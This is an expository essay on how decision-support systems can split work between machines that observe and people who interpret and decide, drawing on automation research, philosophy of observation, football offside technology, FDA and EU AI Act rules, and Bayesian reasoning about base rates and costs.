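# Machines that observe and people who judge: dividing the work in decision-support systems

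## What a decision-support system does, and the idea of letting it only observe

A decision-support system is a computer system that gives a person information or advice for a decision the person still has to make. Hospitals use such systems to monitor patients, airlines to warn pilots of ice, and armed forces to track possible targets. The systems differ in how much of the work they take over. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes a range from software that only presents relevant data to software that leaves the operator out of the decision. One idea is that the machine should only observe and report what it detects, leaving a person to work out what the report means and what to do about it.

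A bedside monitor in an intensive care unit, for example, might be connected to a patient who had abdominal surgery the day before. During the night the patient's blood pressure falls to 80 over 45 and the heart rate climbs to 125. A simple monitor sounds a tone and shows the two figures. A more advanced one also gives a diagnosis, such as septic shock, a collapse of blood pressure caused by infection. Another might recommend noradrenaline, a drug that narrows the blood vessels and raises blood pressure, and a monitor connected to the infusion pump could start the drug itself. But the same two figures could also come from internal bleeding, in which case the patient needs blood and perhaps surgery. Or somebody may have hung the pressure sensor too high, so that it reads low, and the heart may be racing from pain.

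Researchers usually describe such differences with the four-stage model. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. The monitor that flags the low blood pressure automates acquisition. Naming septic shock is analysis, recommending noradrenaline is decision selection, and running the pump is implementation.

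Each stage can be automated to any degree, from not at all to fully. At the decision stage, for instance, a monitor might list several possible treatments, suggest just one, or order that one unless a doctor vetoes it in time. The degree can differ among the four stages, so it has to be stated for each one. A hospital could let software make the diagnosis by itself and leave the treatment to the doctor, or have the doctor enter a diagnosis and let software choose the drug and the dose.

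The model gives designers a way to frame the question of where to stop, but it does not favour stopping early. Under the model, designers should first consider how a given arrangement affects human performance, then factors such as the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. The model is also a simplification. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a fellow researcher, agree with him that models of this kind may not describe what operators do in complex real systems, where teamwork and trust matter as well as information processing.

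### The principle, and what it is not

In these terms, the principle is to automate the acquisition of information and leave interpretation and decision to a person. An observation here is a report of what is present or measured, such as a location, a count or a length, without a statement of what it means for the case. "Pressure 80 over 45, down from 120 over 70 an hour ago" is an observation. An interpretation is a statement of what the observations mean for the case, such as a diagnosis. A recommendation is a machine output that names an action to take. The principle therefore keeps the machine out of the third and fourth stages. It is less clear how much of the second stage the machine may do, because analysis includes both simple arithmetic and diagnosis.

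A machine can report only observations and still leave its user badly informed. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard, in part because they believed the aircraft was descending towards them when it was climbing. Their display did not show how fast the altitude was changing. Cummings recounts that controllers had to compare readings from different moments and work out the change in their heads, on scratch pads or on a calculator, during combat. The principle of only observing does not require leaving out this rate, since a machine can report a rate of climb without indicating whether the aircraft is hostile.

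Experimenters tend to speak of displays rather than stages. A status display shows the state of the situation without recommending an action, and a command display recommends one. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared the two with pilots in simulated icing conditions. The two terms do not match the principle exactly. A screen that reads "septic shock" counts as a status display because it names no action, but the machine has already made the diagnosis. Evidence for status displays therefore supports withholding recommendations, but only sometimes supports withholding interpretations too.

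The principle is easily confused with other arrangements that keep a person in the process, such as having the machine recommend an action and a person approve it. The American Patriot missile system worked roughly like this in the Iraq war, when it shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three people. Its operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, after the machine had already interpreted the radar track and chosen a response. More time would no doubt have helped, but the machine would still have done the interpreting.

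Adding an explanation to a recommendation doesn't turn it into an observation either. If a monitor recommends noradrenaline and lists its reasons (low pressure, fast pulse, high temperature), the doctor can check them, which may well be valuable. But she still starts from the machine's answer and reads the evidence it selected to support that answer. A monitor that only observed would show her the evidence without recommending a treatment.

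Supervision is even further from the principle. If the pump adjusts the dose by itself while a nurse watches for problems, the machine performs all four stages and the nurse only monitors it. This nearly reverses the principle, under which the machine does the watching.

### The Fitts list

The idea of dividing work according to what people and machines each do well is much older than the four-stage model. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, asked what human controllers should do in the air traffic system of the future. The ten psychologists, writing for an American government board, set out four possibilities: a fully automatic system; an automatic system with people monitoring it; a semi-automatic system with people performing certain critical functions; and a system that people control with the help of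 equipment that analyses, transmits and displays data. The last resembles the observing machine, though its equipment would also do some analysis.

They thought poorly of having people monitor machines. People who have little to do for long periods grow bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, and a controller who has not been following the traffic cannot take over sensibly when the machine fails. They suggested that machines should monitor people instead, for example by making it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of space.

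The Fitts list, as later researchers call it, compares people with the machines of 1951 in eleven statements. It was meant to help divide the work between them.

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and working flexibly | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
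| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

The list supports only half of the principle. It gives judgment to people, but it also gives them detection and perception, which the principle assigns to the machine. This was reasonable in 1951. The report notes that the human eye can detect the flare of a match fifteen miles away on a dark night, and that no instrument matched people at recognising a familiar object from a new angle. It also warns that nobody could foresee what machines would later do. Sixty years later, *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) could name face recognition and lip-reading among the tasks at which computers surpassed people, at least under certain circumstances,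 and computers could by then do inductive reasoning through machine learning. So the principle cannot rest on a fixed list of what people and machines do best. If machines can overtake people at detection, they might also do so at judgment, and anyone who wants to leave judgment to people needs a reason that would still hold if that happened.

Critics complained about more than the list's age. They objected that it assigns each function permanently, even though the better performer may change with the workload or the circumstances, and that it leaves out motivation, training and the organisation in which people work. Some thought it was a mistake to compare people with machines at all. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) describes a discipline that measured people against machines and then tried, through training, design and automation, to make people perform as reliably as the machines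 did.

Dekker and Woods (2002) went furthest in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, arguing that asking "who does what" cannot work because automating one task changes the rest of the job, and people adapt their skills and routines in response. ("MABA-MABA" is a nickname for such lists, from "men are better at, machines are better at".) They preferred to ask how to make people and machines work well together. Fitts himself regretted the list by 1962, when he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

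De Winter and Dodou still defend the list. They argue that it captures the main regularity of automation, that designers automate a function when the machine does it better, and that it was never a recipe to follow line by line. They add that designers can't use theories of human and machine teamwork, whatever their other merits, to decide whether to automate a given function. This reply is fair as far as it goes, because somebody has to decide whether the monitor will display a diagnosis, and the advice to "make them get along" does not settle that.

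But Dekker and Woods's objection to the list also applies to the observing machine, since the principle of letting it only observe also assigns tasks to person and machine. Even when interpretation is left to the doctor, the machine changes how the doctor interprets. A doctor who spends the night answering flags may examine fewer patients and know each of them less well than one who walks the ward. The system should therefore be judged by how good the decisions are when person and machine work together, and comparing the two working separately will not reveal that.

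### Three claims to test

Supporters of the principle make three claims, none of which is true by definition: it makes joint decisions more reliable, users more readily accept a machine that only observes, and it keeps people in charge.

The argument about reliability begins with the software's errors. An algorithm can account only for the conditions its designers built in, and Cummings calls it brittle because it may produce wrong or misleading suggestions outside them. The literature uses two concepts to discuss whether the person will notice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it does not flag, because one relies on the machine instead of checking. Situation awareness is a person's current knowledge of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The argument is that a doctor who has reached the diagnosis herself knows why she is giving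 the drug and what should follow, so if the pressure fails to rise, she will doubt the diagnosis sooner than a doctor who has only approved a recommendation.

The bias can be strong. In an experiment by Skitka and colleagues, which Cummings cites, people watched a set of gauges while doing a tracking task, and an automated aid gave them directives. Of the 40 participants, 39 followed wrong directives despite contrary evidence they could have checked. This shows that people will act on bad recommendations, but not that they would have done better overall with the gauges alone, because an aid that is right most of the time also prevents mistakes. Sarter and Schroeder compared kinds of display and concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

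A machine that only observes gives people no recommendation to obey, but it can still lead to the other form of automation bias, in which people stop looking for problems themselves. A nurse who counts on the monitor to flag trouble may overlook a patient whose trouble it misses. The argument for limiting machines to observation is also weak for some work. Cummings accepts that full automation is often best for tasks that need no flexibility and in which the system seldom fails.

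The claim about acceptance concerns whether people will use the system at all. A machine that gives a verdict competes with the judgment that doctors and pilots have spent years acquiring, whereas one that gives a measurement does not. David Woods, who co-wrote the attack on the Fitts list, made a related criticism of machine experts that deliver solutions for a person to accept or reject. A tired doctor might prefer the verdict, though. Acceptance and reliability can also differ, since people may like a system that doesn't improve their decisions or refuse one that would.

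The claim about control is partly moral. Cummings argues that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from their actions, and that operators may give up their sense of responsibility because the automation seems to be in charge. A system that only observes gives them no recommendation to blame. There may be other ways to keep people responsible, though. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people who had to justify their strategies and results in a flight simulation missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong directives, even with the aid still in place. A system that only observes also still influences decisions through what it displays. If the monitor shows the blood pressure but not the fluid collecting in the surgical drain, the doctor decides freely, but based on the facts displayed.

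## Where observation ends and interpretation begins

A designer who wants a machine to report only observations needs a way to tell them from interpretations. "Pressure 80 over 45" is clearly an observation and "septic shock" an interpretation, but many outputs fall somewhere between the two. Some philosophers of science have doubted that observation and interpretation can be separated, arguing that what people observe already depends on what they believe. If they are right, a machine that people have built and trained is unlikely to supply facts free of anybody's opinions.

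### The argument that observation depends on theory

The classic version comes from *Patterns of Discovery* (Hanson, 1965; first published 1958). Hanson imagines two astronomers, Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe, watching the dawn. Kepler thinks the earth moves and the sun stands still, and Tycho thinks the reverse. Hanson asks whether they see the same thing. The natural answer is that they have the same visual data but interpret it differently. The same light reaches both men's eyes, and if each drew what he saw, the drawings might be identical.

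Hanson finds this answer too simple. He points to a line drawing of a cube, which a viewer sees now from above and now from below. Nothing on the page changes when the cube flips, and the viewer does not perform a second step of interpreting. Interpretation is an activity that takes time. A historian can be halfway through interpreting a war, but nobody is ever halfway through interpreting the cube. Hanson concludes that seeing is itself a "theory-laden" undertaking, shaped by what the viewer knows. Where a child sees a complicated lamp, a physicist sees an X-ray tube without doing anything extra.

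Hanson writes that a surgeon simply sees that a wound is septic. To her this feels like an observation, but "septic" states what the redness and pus mean for the patient, so in a decision-support system it would count as an interpretation. The line between observation and interpretation therefore can't depend on what seems immediate to an expert.

Hanson also thought that instruments such as cameras and electric eyes are blind, because seeing requires knowledge of what one is looking at. On this view, a bedside monitor only produces a record that lets a nurse observe the patient. This is compatible with the principle, which requires only a record from the machine.

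Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, took the argument further in 1962. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009, revised January 2026) describes some of his evidence. The psychologists Bruner and Postman gave people brief glimpses of playing cards, including impossible ones such as a black four of hearts. People reported seeing ordinary cards, and described the odd ones correctly only after repeated exposures. Kuhn inferred that scientists with conflicting theories would also have different visual experiences of the same experiment.

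Scientists with conflicting theories have sometimes agreed on what they saw. Joseph Priestley believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, while Antoine Lavoisier came to believe that it uses up oxygen. Priestley taught Lavoisier to test a gas by adding nitric oxide to a sample held over water and noting how far the water level moved. Priestley thought the change showed how much phlogiston the gas contained, and Lavoisier came to think it showed how much oxygen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lavoisier kept reporting the same water levels as Priestley even after giving up the phlogiston theory.

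In *Observation Reconsidered*, Fodor (1984) used psychology to defend the idea that observation can be neutral between theories. He argued that the case against this idea depends on the assumption that perception shades continuously into thought. In his alternative account, as summarised in *Is perception informationally encapsulated?* (2001), perception runs on modules that are fast, automatic and closed off from most of what a person believes. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer, even to somebody who has measured the lines and believes they are equal. If perception works like this, then Kepler and Tycho share a layer of perception that their astronomical beliefs cannot affect.

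Churchland (1988) thought this was almost certainly wrong, and that it would not give Fodor what he wanted even if it were right. In a passage Fodor (1988) quotes in reply, Churchland allowed that if everyone's perception contained the same fixed assumptions about the world, those shared assumptions might produce some limited consensus among human perceivers, but would hardly make them neutral.

This objection matters more for machines than for people. A detector is well insulated in Fodor's sense, since the nurse's hopes and fears don't affect it unless somebody feeds them in. But its training has built in assumptions that every copy shares. If a thousand hospitals run the same software and get the same answer, their agreement is no better evidence than one answer.

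The line between observation and interpretation is still useful, provided it does not have to separate pure fact from theory. Even a mercury thermometer needs a theory to convert the height of a column into a temperature. The line can instead be drawn by whether a reading depends on the theory being tested. Kosso (1998), in *Observation*, suggests that every scientific observation may be influenced by background theories, but not necessarily by the theory it is meant to test. A blood pressure reading relies on the physics of the sensor and does not presuppose an infection, so a doctor can use it as evidence for or against septic shock. But an alarm trained on patients whose doctors had diagnosed septic shock already contains those doctors' idea of the disease.

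When people disagree about a report, they can often retreat to one that claims less. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an investigator might say that a patient with a fever and red spots has measles, measles symptoms, or just red spots. *Terminal obsession* calls this "winding back" and argues that it can remove the influence of any particular theoretical term. For example, "septic shock" winds back to "pressure 80 over 45" and, if somebody suspects that the sensor is too high on its pole, to "the sensor reads 80 over 45". Winding back has no final level, but the doctor only has to go far enough to drop the disputed idea. Going further would lose information she could have used.

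### Judgments inside a machine that only observes

A machine's output can reflect human judgment even when the machine makes no diagnosis. That judgment can enter through the categories the machine's makers taught it, the threshold for raising a flag, and the choice of what to show first.

The categories a detector reports come from people. Engineers usually collect examples that people have labelled and train the software to reproduce the labels. Hanson opens his chapter with two microbiologists looking at the same prepared slide. One sees a Golgi body, a part of the cell, and the other sees a clot caused by bad staining. If engineers had trained a detector only on slides labelled by the first microbiologist, it would have reported every clot as a Golgi body and given its position and width, as if the identification were also a measurement. The position and width might be accurate, but nothing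 on the screen would show that the identification depended on the judgement of the person who labelled the slides.

People who label data also tidy it. In 1875 Arthur Worthington studied splashes of milk by the light of brief flashes and drew them as neat, symmetrical stars. When he switched to photography in 1894, the splashes turned out to be ragged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he then went back to his old drawings and found that he had recorded some irregular splashes at the time but dismissed them as accidents. Someone who leaves blurred or peculiar images out of a training set does much the same, and the machine then learns from cleaner images than those it will have to process in use. A fixed list of categories also limits what the machine can report. A detector trained only to find growths in the bowel will not report a bleeding vessel, however plainly it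 shows in the picture.

Thresholds are easy to overlook because they look technical. Most detectors compute a number and raise a flag when it passes a set level. That level can change even when the measurement does not, as it has in football's offside system, which measures where players are. UNB's *FIFA introduces advanced offside technology for 2026 World Cup* reports that the new version alerts the assistant referee when a player is more than 10 centimetres offside, whereas versions tested at two earlier tournaments did so only at more than 50 centimetres. A player 30 centimetres offside would therefore trigger an alert under the new setting but not under the old one, even though his position is the same.

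Somebody had to decide how much certainty an alert requires. FIFA, football's world governing body, wants early flags partly because players can get hurt in the seconds between an offside and the whistle. But a mistaken flag stops an attack that might have ended in a goal. Setting a sensible threshold means weighing these harms and considering how often offsides occur, which goes beyond measuring where a player's foot was. The designers could avoid this judgment by showing the distance for every pass and raising no flags, but an assistant referee running along the touchline cannot read a stream of distances. The trade-off is similar in a hospital, where a nurse with one patient may welcome the raw trend but a nurse with twelve needs an alert.

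A system can steer a person by choosing what to show first, even if it states nothing false and applies no cut-off. Kuhn illustrated the point with a pendulum. An Aristotelian physicist, who thought of the weight as struggling to fall, would have measured how heavy it was, how high it had been raised and how long it took to come to rest. Galileo cared about the length of the string, the angle and the time of each swing. Both could have recorded accurate figures, but only Galileo's would have led to a law of pendulums. *Theory Dependence and Observation* likewise treats attention as a separate way for theory to influence observation, because theory can direct where people look even when it does not alter what they see there.

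Software that lists cases has to put them in some order, and that order can be an interpretation. Sorting the night's brain scans by arrival time follows a rule anyone can state and involves no judgment about the patients. Putting the scans that probably show bleeding first involves a judgment about every patient in the queue, including those moved down. This may well be the better system, since a bleed shouldn't wait until noon. But it goes beyond observation, even though the doctor can still open every scan and the screen never shows the word "bleeding".

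### Tests for an observation

Given these hidden judgments, a designer can ask practical questions about an output, such as whether people with different aims could accept it. Priestley and Lavoisier could both accept the water level, and a prosecutor and a defence lawyer can both accept that a car was travelling at 74 kilometres an hour. The philosopher Carl Hempel similarly wanted observation reports to state facts that different people could establish for themselves, such as a pointer lining up with a mark on a dial.

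Agreement among observers does not guarantee that their reports are correct. In a dispute over whether certain elements give off particles when bombarded, Hans Pettersson's assistants watched a screen for faint flashes and reported seeing them, while Ernest Rutherford's laboratory did not. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited and secretly changed the equipment while the assistants watched, so that for part of the time no particles could reach the screen. They reported flashes at almost the same rate throughout. The assistants had probably always agreed with one another. Chadwick settled the matter by checking their reports against a condition in which he knew the answer.

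A designer should also ask whether a person can check the output against the raw data alone. "Raw" can only mean the data that went into the machine, such as an image, trace or recording, because other instruments have already processed it. If a person also needs a blood test or the patient's history to decide whether the output is right, the output is more than a report of what the machine detected.

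The remaining test is whether the output stays the same when the stakes change. Suppose the evidence is identical but the consequences of a mistake are ten times as serious. A measured distance should stay the same, but a flag might appear or disappear. This test can detect thresholds that the other two miss, but it often misses diagnoses, because whether a patient has an infection does not depend on the consequences of a wrong diagnosis. An output ought to pass all three tests before anyone treats it as an observation.

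A heart trace records the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin. A machine reading the trace might report that the QT interval, which runs from the start of each main spike to the end of the wave after it, lasts 470 milliseconds. A cardiologist treating the patient and a drug company looking for side effects could both use the figure. They might disagree over a few milliseconds, because the end of the wave is often blurred, but they would settle the disagreement by looking at the trace. The figure does not depend on how dangerous a long interval would be. Whether "prolonged" is also an observation is less clear, since somebody has to choose where normal ends.

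"Infarction", the death of heart muscle from lack of blood, is a different kind of output. One sign of it is that the trace sits higher than it should after the main spike, but inflammation around the heart can also cause this, as can a harmless variation in some healthy people. The doctor also has to consider the chest pain, the blood tests and perhaps pictures of the arteries, so "infarction" fails the raw-data test. Giving a probability doesn't help much. "Infarction, 70 per cent" wouldn't change with the stakes, and people with different aims might accept it, but nobody can check the figure against the trace, because it depends on how common infarctions are among similar patients.

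The position of a box drawn round a growth on a screen is an observation, because anyone can look inside the box and see whether something is there. But the machine draws the box only when its score passes a threshold, and a maker who worried more about missed cancers would lower the threshold and get more boxes from the same video. Whether a box appears therefore depends partly on a judgement about the stakes, even though its position does not. This is tolerable in practice if the hospital knows the threshold and doctors do not take a screen without boxes to mean that the bowel is clear. Calling the growth "suspicious" involves more interpretation, because the word means roughly that the growth is likely enough to be dangerous to justify doing something about it. That combines a probability with a view about what is worth doing, so two doctors could agree on every visible feature of the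 growth and still disagree about whether it is suspicious.

Surveillance software might report a "raised arm" when a person's hand is above the shoulder, which a viewer can confirm by pausing the video. The person may be hailing a taxi or about to hit somebody, and a report of "aggressive behaviour" chooses between these interpretations. A shop's security guard and the person's lawyer would accept the first report but dispute the second, and a shop that had just been robbed might want the software to report aggression more readily. If the video showed a punch landing, that might settle the question, but the software could then report the punch instead of labelling the behaviour aggressive.

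Some judgments in a machine are acceptable. "Raised arm" depends on a decision about how high counts as raised, and "growth" on a decision about what counts as a growth. Such decisions are tolerable when people make them openly, before the case arises, and when they do not already answer the question the user has to decide. The same label can therefore be an observation for one job and an interpretation for another. "Person" is a plain report for a machine that counts museum visitors. For a weapon that may fire on soldiers but not on civilians, "person" would leave the important question undecided, and "soldier" would decide it.

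### Three rulebooks

Football's offside rule separates a player's position from his involvement in play. His position is a matter of geometry. He is in an offside position if he is nearer the opponents' goal line than both the ball and the second-last defender when a team-mate plays the ball, with some exceptions. He commits an offence only if he then becomes involved, for example by playing the ball or blocking the goalkeeper's view of it, and deciding whether he did often calls for judgment.

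FIFA's *Faster offside decisions, more stable referee body cams and more analysis opportunities* (2026) describes how the system at the 2026 World Cup divided offside decisions between software and officials. Each stadium had 16 tracking cameras, and FIFA had scanned every player in three dimensions so that the software could place his body precisely. According to Johannes Holzmüller, FIFA's director of innovation, the system covered only positional offside, and the officials still decided whether a player who did not touch the ball had interfered with play.

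A player's position does well on the tests. Two teams in a final have opposing aims, but both can accept a measurement of where a shoulder was. Viewers can check the measurement against the pictures, and it would be the same in a friendly match. The categories still involve choices, such as which parts of the body count (arms do not), but the game's lawmakers settled those in public long before kick-off.

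At the 2022 tournament, the system sent its alerts to the video officials, who had to validate the proposed decision before telling the referee on the pitch. FIFA gave this as the reason for calling the system "semi-automated". In 2026, alerts for clear offsides went straight to the officials on the field. According to UNB's report, assistant referees kept the final authority over when to raise the flag. Even so, a sound in the ear at the moment of play comes close to an instruction to flag. The system still determines only position, but the official has less time to consider that alongside other facts.

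Interference can be partly measured too. The same cameras let FIFA rebuild the match in three dimensions, and the video assistant referee can use the reconstruction to check whether an attacker blocked the goalkeeper's view. A computer could presumably calculate whether the attacker's body lay between the goalkeeper's eyes and the ball. That would turn one part of the referee's judgment into an observation, but the referee would still have to judge the rest, such as whether the obstruction made any difference. As measurement improves, observation can replace more of the referee's judgment, and officials can get a reasonably clear idea from the rule of which parts it would replace.

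American law on medical software draws a very different line. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To be excluded, software must meet four conditions. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), its makers must not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system. The other three conditions, according to AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* (2026), are that the software displays, analyses or prints medical information, that its recommendations support a health professional's judgment without replacing it, and that the professional can review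 the reasoning behind them.

The result is nearly the reverse of the principle that machines should only observe. Take a patient with a small spot on the lung. One program takes the spot's width, eight millimetres, from the radiologist's written report and recommends a follow-up scan based on published guidelines. If it shows its reasons, it may well be exempt from regulation as a device. Another program measures the spot on the scan and reports "eight millimetres" with no advice. Because it analyses a medical image, it does not qualify for the exemption and remains regulated.

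The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), and issued another revision on 29 January, according to Chen's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The revisions did not move the boundary between observation and interpretation. Covington finds no fundamental deregulatory shift, and Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) finds the condition on images and signals largely unchanged.

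According to AGG's summary, the revision clarified that repeated or sequential measurements count as a pattern, while a single measurement at one point in time does not. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) adds that the FDA describes signal acquisition systems as measuring continuously, nearly continuously or in a stream. Software that suggests a tablet based on one blood pressure reading from a clinic visit may therefore qualify for the exemption, but software that monitors the pressure overnight and flags a fall does not, even though a fall in pressure is a very simple observation. The FDA had already accepted in 2022 that single and continuous samples lie on a continuum, so some cases in between will be hard to classify.

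There is a reasonable argument for the American rule, though Congress may not have had exactly this in mind. A doctor can follow the steps of software that reasons from facts she can read, and object to one of them, but software that reads an image has no comparable steps to show her. She can check an area the software has marked, but if it misses a growth, nothing on the screen prompts her to look. A mistaken observation also affects every later judgment, including hers. The American exemption never covers the work of a machine that only observes, so supporters of the principle cannot assume that observation is the safe part to hand over.

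The rule is crude because, at this step, it depends on what goes into the software and not on how much the output interprets. A program that measures scans and one that diagnoses cancer from them both lose the exemption, although the harm each could do is very different. Neither is banned, but both remain devices, and the FDA can demand evidence that they work.

The European Union's AI Act focuses mainly on what the system contributes to a decision. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, in areas such as hiring, education, policing and migration, and systems for those uses must meet extra requirements. Article 6(3) exempts a system that does not pose a significant risk of harm, chiefly because it does not materially influence the decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains the four ways to qualify for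 this exemption. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment.

The Commission's examples roughly follow the distinction between observing and interpreting. Software for a visa office may scan documents, convert them to text, file them in fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it ranks documents in a way that evaluates them, hides some, labels any as "useful" or "less useful", or suggests a next step. A school's software may sort applications by the grade each child is applying for, but not by how suitable the child seems. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) highlights another permitted case, software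 that organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it.

Unlike the American condition, this line takes account of the judgment already built into the earlier step. The Commission reasons that a score or a ranking affects the assessment more broadly than a procedural task would. The EU's Court of Justice had gone further in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Under the draft, requiring human involvement does not by itself exempt a system. If a provider splits a system into parts that look harmless but jointly influence a decision, the Commission assesses them as one system.

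Some of the boundaries are stricter than the principle requires. A system can never use the exemption if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate aspects of them such as their reliability or health. Grouping people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling. The draft's main example of preparatory work is a program that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and guidelines. The Commission approves of it partly because it does not analyse the case. An observing machine usually does report on the case, so it would have to fit under another heading, such as narrow procedural tasks, which include turning unstructured documents into structured data.

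Emotion recognition counts as high-risk. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that the draft includes AI in smartwatches in this category if it detects feelings while tracking data such as heart rate. Calling someone with a pulse of 110 "anxious" is an interpretation, just as calling a raised arm "aggressive" is, since the person may have just climbed the stairs. The exemption also does not cover AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, for which EU product law requires an outside safety check, regardless of whether the AI interprets what it observes.

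The European position is less settled than the American rule. The Commission published the draft in May 2026 and, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, took comments until 23 July ahead of formal adoption. The EU also amended the act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, they will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Providers will make the first assessment of whether they qualify, including companies that want their ranking to count as filing.

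## Evidence, base rates and costs: what the machine can supply and what the person must add

The rules for football, medical software and visa offices all sort a machine's outputs by kind, whereas probability theory divides the work by the quantities that a decision requires. Suppose a monitor on a surgical ward raises a flag whenever a patient's blood pressure and pulse follow a pattern typical of internal bleeding, and a doctor must then decide whether to order an urgent scan. Her decision depends on how strongly the flag points to bleeding, how likely bleeding was before the flag, and how bad it would be to scan needlessly or to miss a bleed.

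The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the flag is if the patient is bleeding than if he is not. The base rate is how common bleeding is among patients like this one, before anyone sees the flag. Bayes' rule combines the two most simply in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 20 per cent chance, for example, is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

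posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds come from the base rate, and the posterior odds give the chance of bleeding after the doctor takes the flag into account.

Costs determine how high that chance must be before she acts. Let C_false alarm be the extra cost of scanning a patient who is not bleeding, C_miss the extra cost of not scanning one who is, and p the probability of bleeding. Scanning then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false alarm, and not scanning has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Scanning is the cheaper choice when p exceeds this threshold:

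C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives a general version of the formula and notes that it can be right to act as if something were true when it is probably false. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

In the formal version of the principle, the machine supplies the likelihood ratio, and the person supplies the base rate for the case and the costs.

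### One flag, two decisions

Suppose the monitor flags 90 per cent of patients who are bleeding (its sensitivity) and 5 per cent of those who are not (a specificity of 95 per cent). The likelihood ratio of a flag is then 90 divided by 5, or 18.

On a day-surgery ward, perhaps 1 patient in 100 bleeds internally. Of 1,000 patients on that ward, 10 are bleeding. The monitor flags 9 of them and about 50 of the other 990, so a flagged patient has about a 15 per cent chance of bleeding. On a ward for emergency surgery, the base rate might be 20 per cent. Of 1,000 patients there, the monitor flags 180 of the 200 who are bleeding and 40 of the other 800, so a flagged patient has about an 82 per cent chance of bleeding.

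If missing a bleed is four times as bad as doing a needless scan, the doctor should scan when the probability of a bleed is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 per cent. She should therefore scan the flagged patient on the emergency ward but not the one on the day ward, although the monitor's output is the same for both. If a miss were ten times as bad, the threshold would fall to about 9 per cent and she should scan both. If the monitor recommended a scan with every flag, its makers would in effect be assuming a base rate and a ratio of harms for wards they had never seen.

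The likelihood ratio of 18 comes from records of how often the flag appeared in patients who were bleeding and in patients who were not. Nobody can check it against one patient's trace, so it is not quite an observation in the sense of the previous section. It may also change between wards. If emergency patients bleed faster, the monitor will probably catch more of them, and a ratio from one ward will be somewhat wrong on another.

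The costs do not always have to come from a person either. In another of Elkan's examples, a bank loses $20 in goodwill if it refuses a legitimate card payment and gains $20 if it refuses a fraudulent one. It loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2 per cent if it approves a legitimate one. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment only if the chance of fraud is above about 40 per cent, but for a $1,000 payment the threshold is about 4 per cent. The software has the amount of every payment, so it can set this threshold better than a clerk could. The case for leaving costs to a person is stronger in medicine, where they depend on factors such as how much the patient dreads another operation.

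The base rate is especially important when events are rare. Raja Parasuraman, who co-wrote the four-stage model, and P. A. Hancock analysed collision warnings for cars in a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999). They considered a system that detects over 99 per cent of impending collisions and gives a false alarm in 0.5 per cent of other situations. If 1 situation in 1,000 is an impending collision, only 1 alarm in 6 is true, and if 1 in 10,000 is, only 1 alarm in 50 is true.

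Parasuraman and Hancock think the chance that an alarm is true should exceed 50 per cent if people are to attend to it. The threshold formula doesn't require the chance to be that high. If a crash is a hundred times as bad as braking for nothing, a driver should brake even when only 1 alarm in 50 is true. But a driver who has braked for nothing 49 times may well ignore the next alarm, so the alarm can fail even though it is worth obeying every time.

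### The base rate inside a machine's probability

Many detectors report a probability instead of a likelihood ratio. That probability already includes a base rate, normally that of the machine's training data. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the example of a medical study that recruits equal numbers of people with and without a disease. A classifier trained on this study will calculate probabilities as if half of all patients had the disease.

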